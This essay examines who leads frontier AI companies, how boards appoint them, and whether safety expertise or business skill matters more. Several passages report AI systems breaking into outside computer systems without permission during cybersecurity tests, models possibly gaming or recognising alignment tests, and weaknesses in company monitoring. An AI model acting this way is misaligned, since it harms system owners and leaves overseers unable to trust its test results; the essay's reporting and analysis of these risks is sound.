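# Who should lead a frontier AI company, and who should choose them

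## The chief executive's job and who holds it

A frontier AI company develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There are perhaps a dozen, most of them in the United States and China. Each has a leader, usually called the chief executive, who runs it day to day and answers to a board of directors or a parent company. These few people have a large say in how the most capable AI systems are built and released, so people disagree about what sort of person should have the job. The dispute is partly about character and skill, but much of it is about company law, because whoever appoints a chief executive can normally dismiss one too, and who holds that power varies widely between companies.

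### What the chief executive decides

The biggest decision is when to train a new model. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, ties up a company's best computers for weeks or months. By early 2025 a single model could cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to train, according to *Researchers United?*, a Brookings essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI.

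A chief executive can hold such a run back. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. According to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies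 are rarely more than a few months apart.

OpenAI's pause earlier that year was less voluntary. AI acting autonomously had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, a cloud provider, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to stop training its own models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported that the pause lasted two weeks.

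Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the industry's temporary slowdowns but told Fortune (2026) that companies need predictable, verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." His complaint is as much about discretion as about speed, since a company's leadership can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

Whoever has authority over training also has authority over what staff work on. As part of the same change of course, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to alignment and related projects, as Rojas (2026) described in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Few decisions at an AI company have more effect on how much safety work gets done, and outsiders would normally never hear of such a move.

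Release dates are more visible. Anthropic has paused some model launches, and Amodei also promised an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on its successors, Lotz reported. Google, by contrast, has sped up its releases. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, released four new versions of its Gemini model in about 50 days in the autumn of 2026, the Chinese financial newswire 财联社 reported in *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026). The laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited the faster pace partly to using AI to help improve AI, the practice that Amodei's wait would delay, and said Google would never entirely give up human supervision of that process.

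A company also has to decide how to divide its computing power between training, serving customers and other uses. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, rents data-centre capacity to rivals including Anthropic and Google. Musk was reportedly so unhappy with the company's AI progress and computing priorities that he renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). 财联社 reported that a plan by Google's parent, Alphabet, to put up to $205 billion into AI in 2026 set off a fall in its shares that erased nearly $500 billion of market value in a single day in October.

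That makes handling investors part of the job, and the chief executive also has to deal with governments. Much of Amodei's November essay, published less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, proposes federal legislation, including compulsory risk assessments and testing. Musk announced that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI after President Trump called for people to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

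The Brookings essay argues that much of the power in a frontier AI company lies with technical staff, not just the chief executive, because so few people can extend what a frontier model does. One technologist estimated that perhaps 100 people could build a state-of-the-art model, though the essay grants that the number has since grown. Standout researchers were earning $5 million or more a year. A company that loses such people can fall behind its competitors. Later events give the argument some support. Google DeepMind lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public call in 2026 for companies to coordinate on the pace of development.

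But the essay also concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that leaders control the training budgets. Staff can constrain the chief executive, sometimes severely, through threats, leaks, resignations and petitions, though they still don't approve training runs.

### From shareholders to chief executive

A chief executive holds none of these powers by right. Section 141 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs OpenAI Group (OpenAI's operating company), Anthropic and most large American companies, puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. Section 142 leaves officers' titles and duties to the company's bylaws and its directors. A chief executive who delays a training run is therefore using authority that the board has delegated and could take back. The board could also require its own vote on every large training run. Amodei announced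 Anthropic's delay with the words "we recently decided", so it is unclear how much of the decision was Amodei's own.

The ordinary chain has two links. Shareholders elect the directors, usually at an annual meeting and with one vote for each share. The directors then appoint the chief executive, and a majority of them can dismiss that person at any time, with or without a reason, although an employment contract may oblige the company to pay compensation. Shareholders who dislike the chief executive cannot do the dismissing themselves. They have to change the directors, either at the next election or, at most companies, by voting them out sooner. (Where directors serve staggered terms, shareholders can usually remove them early only for cause, such as serious misconduct.)

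Delaware gives companies almost complete freedom to decide who elects their directors. A company's charter can give one class of shares ten votes each, or give a special class the right to elect some or all of the directors. Frontier AI companies have made heavy use of this freedom, so the people who put up most of the money often don't control who chooses the leader. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, a trust without a financial stake elects most of Anthropic's board, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta with a minority of its shares.

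Inside a large parent company the chain is longer and the board further away. Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, so its head reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and it was Pichai who announced the unit's change of leadership in August 2026, as recounted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). Alphabet's directors choose Pichai. Mustafa Suleyman has the title of chief executive at Microsoft AI, but that too is a division, and Suleyman's position depends on Microsoft's management in the same way. (Microsoft is a Washington corporation and SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas in 2024. The details of the law differ there, but shareholders still elect directors and directors still appoint the chief executive.)

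Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders two duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding, and Delaware courts find a breach only if they were grossly negligent. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit instead of their own, which includes making an honest effort to monitor serious risks to the company. Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed in 2009 that officers, including the chief executive, owe the same duties.

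Judges usually defer to boards. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors with no conflict of interest were informed and acted in good faith. Choosing a chief executive is plainly a business judgment, so a shareholder who sues merely because they think the board picked the wrong person will rarely succeed.

### What a public benefit corporation adds

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose charters state a public purpose. Section 365 of the Delaware statute requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and that public purpose. Directors of an ordinary corporation can also spend money on the public good, but they have to be able to connect it to the long-run interest of shareholders. A PBC's directors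 don't need that justification and may openly accept a lower profit for the sake of the mission.

The statute gives directors wide discretion and sets no weights for the interests they must balance. A decision stands if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it, and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. A board would probably pass that test whether it delayed a model for six months on safety grounds or released it the next week after a careful discussion.

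Enforcement is also narrow, because only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty. Under section 367, they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At a private company worth $500 billion, as OpenAI was in October 2025, 2% is $10 billion of stock. At a listed company of the same size, the threshold would be $2 million, which any mid-sized investment fund could meet. A member of the public harmed by a model may have claims under other laws but cannot use this one, because under section 365 the public purpose creates no duty to the people who stand to benefit from it. The company must report on its pursuit of that purpose at least every two years, but only to its shareholders. Shareholders can also vote to give up PBC status, by a simple majority unless the charter requires more.

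Some people choose to form a public benefit corporation (PBC) for the freedom it gives them. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to co-found a PBC called Discovery Loop. He said that a team working outside a public company is free to make decisions that are not purely in its financial interest, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's move to a stock market listing is now testing whether a PBC can keep that freedom as a public company.

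The statute sets no qualifications for a chief executive. It has no equivalent of the fit and proper test, an official check of honesty, competence and finances that many countries apply to senior bankers. Nor does it require anyone at the top to understand AI or AI safety. OpenAI Group and Anthropic share the same legal form, but their chief executives have had very different careers. Altman came up through start-ups and start-up investing, and Amodei through biology and AI research.

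### Who holds the posts

The people below lead ten of the best-known developers. The last column gives the date at which each is known to have held the post.

| Company | Leader | Training | Earlier career | Route to the post | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | Computer science at Stanford; left without a degree | Founded Loopt, a location app; ran Y Combinator, a start-up investor | Co-founder; chief executive since 2019 | July 2026 |
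| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Doctorate in physics, Princeton (work in biophysics) | AI research at Baidu, Google and OpenAI | Co-founder | Nov 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president | Doctorate in computer science, New York University | Set up DeepMind's deep learning team; chief technology officer | Internal promotion, August 2026 | Nov 2026 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Harvard; left without a degree | Started Facebook as a student | Founder | 2025 |
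| SpaceX's AI business (formerly xAI) | Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX; Michael Nicolls runs the unit | Musk: physics and economics, University of Pennsylvania | Musk: PayPal, SpaceX, Tesla. Nicolls: Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service | Musk: founder. Nicolls: transfer within SpaceX | Musk: Oct 2026. Nicolls: May 2026 |
| Microsoft AI | Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive | Oxford; left without a degree | Co-founded DeepMind and Inflection AI | Outside hire, 2024 | Aug 2026 |
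| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, chief executive | Doctorate in computer science, Toronto | Google; co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI | Co-founder; chief executive since July 2025 | 2025 |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati, chief executive | Mechanical engineering, Dartmouth | Tesla; chief technology officer of OpenAI | Co-founder | 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, chief executive | Master's in information engineering, Zhejiang University | Co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund | Founder | 2025 |
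| Moonshot AI (the Kimi models) | Yang Zhilin, chief executive | Doctorate in computer science, Carnegie Mellon | Language-model research; an earlier AI start-up | Co-founder | 2025 |

Half of these posts are dated 2025, and one or more may have changed hands since, as Google's did. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Suleyman and Shane Legg, gave up the title of chief executive on August 5, 2026 and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations but not the title. The new job covers Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app, and Kavukcuoglu remains Google's chief AI architect, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*.

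How much this changed is debatable. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news, but Peers thought it meant little, because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day (*What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*). If Peers is right, one person at Google DeepMind had held the title for some time while another did most of the work, so a title may not show who is running a laboratory.

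It is hard to say who leads SpaceX's AI business, for a similar reason. Nicolls, the senior vice president in charge of Starlink, became xAI's president in the spring of 2026 and told staff that the company was "clearly behind" its competitors, according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. By early May every co-founder except Musk had left (Wayt, 2026, *SpaceX and xAI*). Musk can overrule Nicolls at will, so it makes sense to count Musk as the leader.

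On that count, eight of the ten founded or co-founded the company they lead. The exceptions are Kavukcuoglu, who was promoted from within, and Suleyman, the one outside hire, who had already co-founded two AI companies. No board on the list has sought an experienced manager from another industry. Four of the ten (Amodei, Kavukcuoglu, Sutskever and Yang) became known as AI researchers. None has spent a whole career on technical safety, though Amodei has worked on AI's risks since 2016 and Sutskever co-led an OpenAI team on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

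Seven of the ten also come from two organisations. Altman, Amodei, Musk, Murati and Sutskever co-founded OpenAI or worked there, and Kavukcuoglu and Suleyman came from DeepMind. Most of these people became chief executive by starting the company, often after leaving one of the others, so their backgrounds are better evidence about who starts AI companies than about who runs them well.

There are four main views on whether people like these are the right ones. One is that the chief executive should have technical safety expertise, meaning skill in finding, measuring and reducing the ways AI systems can cause harm, because a leader without it must take other people's word on whether a model is safe to train or release. A second view favours public standing and business skill, because a company that runs out of money, or that governments won't listen to, will have little influence over how AI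 turns out. Others would look first for commitment to the mission, the public purpose in the company's founding documents, since the hardest decisions are likely to be those where the mission conflicts with making money. And some doubt that anyone can reliably pick the right person, and would rather put the effort into strong checks on whoever holds the post, including a board able and willing to dismiss them.

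## The case for a leader with technical safety expertise

People who want a technical expert to lead a frontier AI company may mean someone who is good at building AI, someone who knows how it goes wrong, or someone who has experience running dangerous operations. A person can be very good at one of these and have little knowledge or experience of the others.

### Three kinds of expertise

Machine-learning researchers make models more capable by designing them, training them and finding out why training runs fail. Kavukcuoglu, Yang and Sutskever all became known for this work. Anyone who wants to make AI safe needs much of the same knowledge, but people who have it can disagree about how worried to be. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for research that underlies modern AI. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI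 could wipe out humanity, while LeCun has repeatedly dismissed the idea.

Safety researchers study the same models, but ask whether a model does what its developers intend when nobody is watching, and what the worst thing is that a user could get it to do. They build tests for dangerous capabilities, look for signs of deception and study what goes on inside a model as it works. Amodei has done some of this, and in 2016 co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential early list of research problems. Of the three skills, safety research is the closest to what people mean by technical safety expertise.

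Managing risk is a distinct skill, and nuclear plants, airlines and chemical works rely on it. Their managers write out the argument that a plant is safe before they start it up. They put several independent barriers between a fault and a disaster, collect reports of near misses, and let operators shut things down. When Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024, he said that "safe" meant safe as in nuclear safety, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* But few AI leaders have any experience of this kind of safety management. Among the heads of the ten best-known developers, only Musk, with rockets and cars, has run a business in a traditionally hazardous industry.

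The accidents of 2026 called for more than one of these skills. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had got into real computer systems without permission during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration left a supposedly sealed test environment open to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A good plant manager might have found the open connection without knowing anything about neural networks, but it takes a safety researcher to work out why a model reasons its way into an attack.

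In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) observed that the AI safety community had largely treated the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as a crisis for alignment. They looked for a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. So a leader's expertise may affect whether a company fixes alignment or cybersecurity problems first.

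### Reading the evidence

The case for an expert leader starts from how hard it is to interpret evidence about a model's dangers. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent", and says even that is putting it "generously". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game the tests.

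Evidence about AI progress can be hard to interpret even with inside access. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, got unusually deep access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of what METR saw had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. If the best evidence is both ambiguous and secret, very few people can check a company's reading of it, and it matters more whether the chief executive is one of them.

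A leader who can't evaluate safety evidence has to rely on subordinates, who usually have a stake in the conclusion. Staff at frontier companies often own shares, and a team that has spent a year on a model wants to see it released. Safety staff have interests too, since their influence depends on people taking the dangers seriously. When two departments disagree, a leader without technical expertise can only go by their track records and how confident they sound.

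Something like this may have happened at Meta, over a much easier question than safety. LeCun, who was then leaving his post as the company's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the benchmark results for Llama 4, the language model Meta released in April 2025, had been misleading. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes Zuckerberg as furious, which suggests he hadn't known. Outsiders can rerun a benchmark within days of a release, but nobody can confirm in that time that a model has no hidden dangerous abilities. Still, having one of the world's most famous researchers on staff didn't prevent the problem at Meta.

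### A week before launch

Suppose a company plans to release a model in a week, and its leader wants to know whether the model can break into a well-defended corporate network on its own. The safety team had the model try 100 times on a simulated network. The model failed every time, so the team reports that it found no evidence of the capability.

If the model has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing no success in 100 tries is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. An attacker who made 500 tries with the same model would have a better than 99% chance of getting in at least once. By a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* failures and no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is 3% here. The team has only a week for testing, and would need about 3,000 failures in a row to bring that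 upper limit down to 0.1%.

A lay leader who is good with numbers could follow all of this, and could also ask who on the team disagrees, how bad it would be if the team were wrong, and what would be lost by a delay. These are good questions that experts sometimes forget to ask, but a leader who asks them still depends on the team's own description of its test.

An expert could ask how hard the testers tried to bring the capability out. A model that fails with basic tools may succeed with better ones, with some extra training on similar tasks, or with ten times as much computing power for each attempt. The expert could also ask whether the model lacked the skill or instead refused, ran out of time or hit a bug in the simulation, and whether the team tested the same version that customers will get.

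The expert would also want to know whether the model seemed to notice the test. METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly on this point in its March review of the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. If models can tell when someone is testing them, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour outside it. A leader who knew this could have the team search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or rerun the test in a more realistic setting.

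Some of the most useful questions come from risk management and need little knowledge of AI, such as which records a search has left out. Anthropic found its first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, but the automated search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed the omission only in August, while gathering material to show METR, and the missing set contained a fourth incident. A second scan, of roughly 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

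Another question is whether every safeguard is switched on. A security blogger pointed out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company had an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch misuse, and didn't notice for a long time. Amodei was able to ask both questions, but an outsider can't tell whether he got a wrong answer or never asked.

There are also things that neither leader could find out in a week, or perhaps at all. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several about the company's own models: they might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believed, their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grew, and they might recognise tests more often than it thought. No one can predict every trick that millions of users will discover after a release, either.

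So the leader has to decide under uncertainty. The options include delaying, releasing the model only to vetted customers, and releasing it with stricter filters. Expertise probably helps most in judging whether a delay would teach the company anything, since two more weeks of testing with better tools might settle the question or add almost nothing. It helps much less in deciding how much risk the public should have to bear, because that isn't a technical question and a safety researcher has no special authority over it.

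### Do researchers trust one of their own?

Supporters also argue that researchers trust expert leaders more. Staff may be more willing to bring bad news to a leader who will understand it, and to accept a costly delay if they respect the leader's judgment. Studies of expert leaders in other fields, such as doctors who run hospitals, give this argument some support.

The evidence from AI companies is mixed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026 and said that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon criticized both companies, though OpenAI's leader came from start-ups and Anthropic's from research. But *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that soon afterwards Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more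 than 10%. Senior staff at many companies would be afraid to say anything similar about their employer's main product.

A prominent argument about whether researchers will follow an outsider took place at Meta. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 the company invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which labels data for training AI, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg remained Meta's chief executive, so the dispute concerns the head of a laboratory rather than the whole company. The reorganisation made Wang the boss of LeCun, who was more than 35 years older and had led AI research at Meta for over a decade.

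LeCun announced his departure that November. In the Financial Times interview in January 2026, he said Wang had "no experience with research or how you practice research" and didn't know what would attract researchers or put them off. He conceded that Wang "learns fast" and "knows what he doesn't know" (Ngo, 2026, *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*). He also predicted that more staff would leave (Small, 2026, *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*).

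The new division had already lost at least eight important employees within two months of its launch, according to eWEEK's *AI Godfather Slams Meta's $300M Bet on 29-Year-Old Boss*. These departures fit LeCun's account but are weak evidence for it. Meta was reportedly offering signing bonuses of $100 million at the time, and people who move for money can easily move again. LeCun was also hardly neutral, since he had lost standing in the reorganisation and left to start his own company.

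Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) defended Meta and argued that the quarrel was really about the future of AI. LeCun thinks that building ever larger language models won't lead to superintelligence. Semafor agreed, but held that this hardly mattered, because every large technology company now needs good language models and Meta had to get "very good and very fast" at building them. If that is the task, a leader who can organise data, computers and people might suit it better than a great scientist who doesn't believe in the project.

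Neither side said much about safety. LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics about catastrophic risk, complained about a lack of research experience. Meta could have answered all his criticisms by choosing an eminent researcher who saw little need to test for dangerous capabilities.

### Amodei and Sutskever in charge

Safety expertise may not make leaders more cautious about advancing the frontier. The safety researchers who founded Anthropic left OpenAI partly because they thought its safety measures were inadequate, yet their company now builds some of the most capable models in the world. It was developing AI twice as fast in 2026 as the year before, even as Amodei called for the industry to slow down, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

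Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, raised a list of complaints with Amodei in October 2026, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and an in-house team designing chips. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended what he calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the standard for everyone else by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He said he had found such practices to be "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". He pointed to steps that had cost Anthropic money, such as the strong safeguards against biological misuse it built after worrying results in trials of how much its models could help someone make a weapon.

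The biological safeguards are a fair example of expertise mattering, since a leader has to take such a trial seriously before paying for them. Amodei's training delay of November 2026 may be another. But the theory behind the race to the top gives an expert a reason to keep developing AI in almost any circumstances. The theory could be right, and a critic could still reply that every safety researcher who accepts it adds another competitor to the race they all worry about. Knowing more about the dangers doesn't settle that argument, because the answer depends on how rival companies and governments respond, and alignment research offers no special insight into that.

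One of Calvin's items bears more directly on technical judgment. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents in which Claude had broken into other people's systems were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than a sign of misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. A company led by an expert gave lawmakers the more comfortable reading of ambiguous evidence about its own product, which is what people fear subordinates would give a lay leader.

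Sutskever's record as a chief executive is harder to judge. He left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after helping in a failed attempt to remove Altman, and by June was starting Safe Superintelligence (Hetzner, 2024, *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*). Its first chief executive was Daniel Gross, an entrepreneur and investor, which left Sutskever free to work on the science. Gross left for Meta on June 29, 2025. Sutskever took over, another co-founder, Daniel Levy, became president, and the company said it would stay independent despite interest from buyers, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"*.

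Ilya Sutskever's AI startup originally split the scientist's job from the chief executive's, and combined them because a rival hired the chief executive. Investors didn't seem to mind that a scientist's company had no product. *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup* (Nolan, 2025) reports that by February 2025 the company was already raising more than $1 billion at a valuation above $30 billion. But it had released no model when Sutskever took charge. As its leader, he had not yet had to decide whether a model should be released, which is the decision his expertise is supposed to prepare him for.

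### What Anthropic could not show

Anthropic is the better test, because it has tried to explain publicly why its models are safe enough. Its 186-page *Risk Report* of August 2026 argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that the company had missed. The report rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

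METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed that part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

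The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but redacted nothing. The reason for the agreement should worry the company most, because reassurance that depends on a model's weakness stops being valid as models improve.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's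 Risk Report* (2026) still judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Some of these are plain mistakes that a company full of scientists ought to have caught. The larger failure is the whole field's, because nobody has invented the methods of measurement that are needed. A chief executive who understands safety research can order a long, candid report and let outsiders assess it, as Amodei did, but can't supply those missing methods. These reviews also all concern a single company, so they can't show whether a company whose leader lacked this expertise would have done worse.

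### Putting the expertise elsewhere

A company can also get technical safety expertise from someone other than the chief executive, as OpenAI does. Altman isn't a researcher, but the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written publicly about the dangers of AI rapidly improving itself. Altman hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, responsible for preparing for severe risks, and promised to work with him on changes across the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Two well-known researchers, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, sit on the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can delay or halt a release.

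A chief scientist sees safety evidence early and usually has the staff's respect. But chief scientists are often also responsible for improving the next model, and they may have little power against the chief executive. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and left within months of losing a dispute with its chief executive. LeCun had a similar title at Meta, and Zuckerberg put Wang above him.

A safety chief can concentrate on the dangers but usually reports to the chief executive, whom they may need to stop. Directors avoid this problem because the chief executive answers to them, but they work part-time and get much of their information from management. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 15% over three years, and urged the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".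 This advice is sensible because he expects to know less than the staff, though more than the public.

The main appeal of an expert chief executive is that one person has both the knowledge and the authority, but that person isn't independent. Amodei may be as well placed as anyone to interpret Anthropic's evidence, but as a co-founder with a large shareholding, he also has as much as anyone to lose from a bad result. Staff who would correct a lay leader on a technical point may hesitate to correct a famous scientist. The leader's knowledge also goes out of date, because meetings with investors and ministers leave little time for reading transcripts.

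That makes a second expert who has some protection from the chief executive more valuable than someone who relays the first expert's views. A chief executive needs to know enough to ask how hard the testers tried and whether the model detected that it was being tested, but a capable person can learn that much without a research career. One way to protect the expert comes from American banking rules, which require the chief risk officer at the largest banks to report directly to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive, so that directors hear bad news from the person who found it.

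## The case for a leader with public standing and business skill

Some people would rather have a leader who is good with investors, suppliers and governments. They argue that a safety researcher could run an AI company very carefully and still have no effect on frontier AI, because the company couldn't afford to build any. The companies that train the leading models largely decide how much testing is normal and how long to delay releasing a worrying model.

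Besides capital, a frontier company needs chips and data centres, researchers whom every rival wants, and government permits and export licences, all of which are in short supply. Having one makes the others easier to get. Researchers join companies that have computing power, suppliers give better terms to a company with rich backers, and investors like companies that employ famous researchers. A persuasive leader can start this process before the company has anything to sell.

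### How Altman raised the money

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, but it received only about $130 million in donations. In March 2019 it created a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, and Altman left Y Combinator to run the company. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft then built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on Microsoft's machines. Later versions of GPT-3 powered ChatGPT, and its success brought in far larger sums.

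| Date | Amount | Main investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Microsoft | Not disclosed |
| January 2023 | About $10 billion, over several years | Microsoft | About $29 billion |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | Thrive Capital, Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank | $157 billion |
| March 2025 | Up to $40 billion | SoftBank | $300 billion |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank | $852 billion |
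| November 2026 | $15 billion by November 12; up to $20 billion planned | Coatue, T. Rowe Price, SoftBank | $1.25 trillion |

OpenAI's last funding round was a partial disappointment. The company had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation but settled for less after AI shares fell, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 金融界's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026). A few days later, CNBC put the total raised so far at $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Still, the $1.25 trillion valuation was almost 50% higher than the one in March.

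Altman has been at least as persuasive with suppliers. Suppliers don't usually give customers a stake in their business, but in October 2025 the chipmaker AMD agreed to let OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI could buy the shares only if it bought enough of AMD's chips and AMD's share price rose far enough.

A frontier company can't stop raising money once it has raised a lot. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public* that OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, up from the $25 billion it had planned in February. At that rate, the $20 billion November round would last a little over five months. This is probably the best argument for putting a fundraiser in charge, since a company with these costs could be in trouble within a year or two of investors losing confidence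 in its leader.

But investors attach conditions to their money. SoftBank could have invested far less in OpenAI in 2025 if OpenAI had not restructured its for-profit business by the end of that year. A leader who is very good at raising money can therefore end up with less freedom to use it for the mission, and any influence the investors gain reduces the influence that people hope to get by choosing a business leader.

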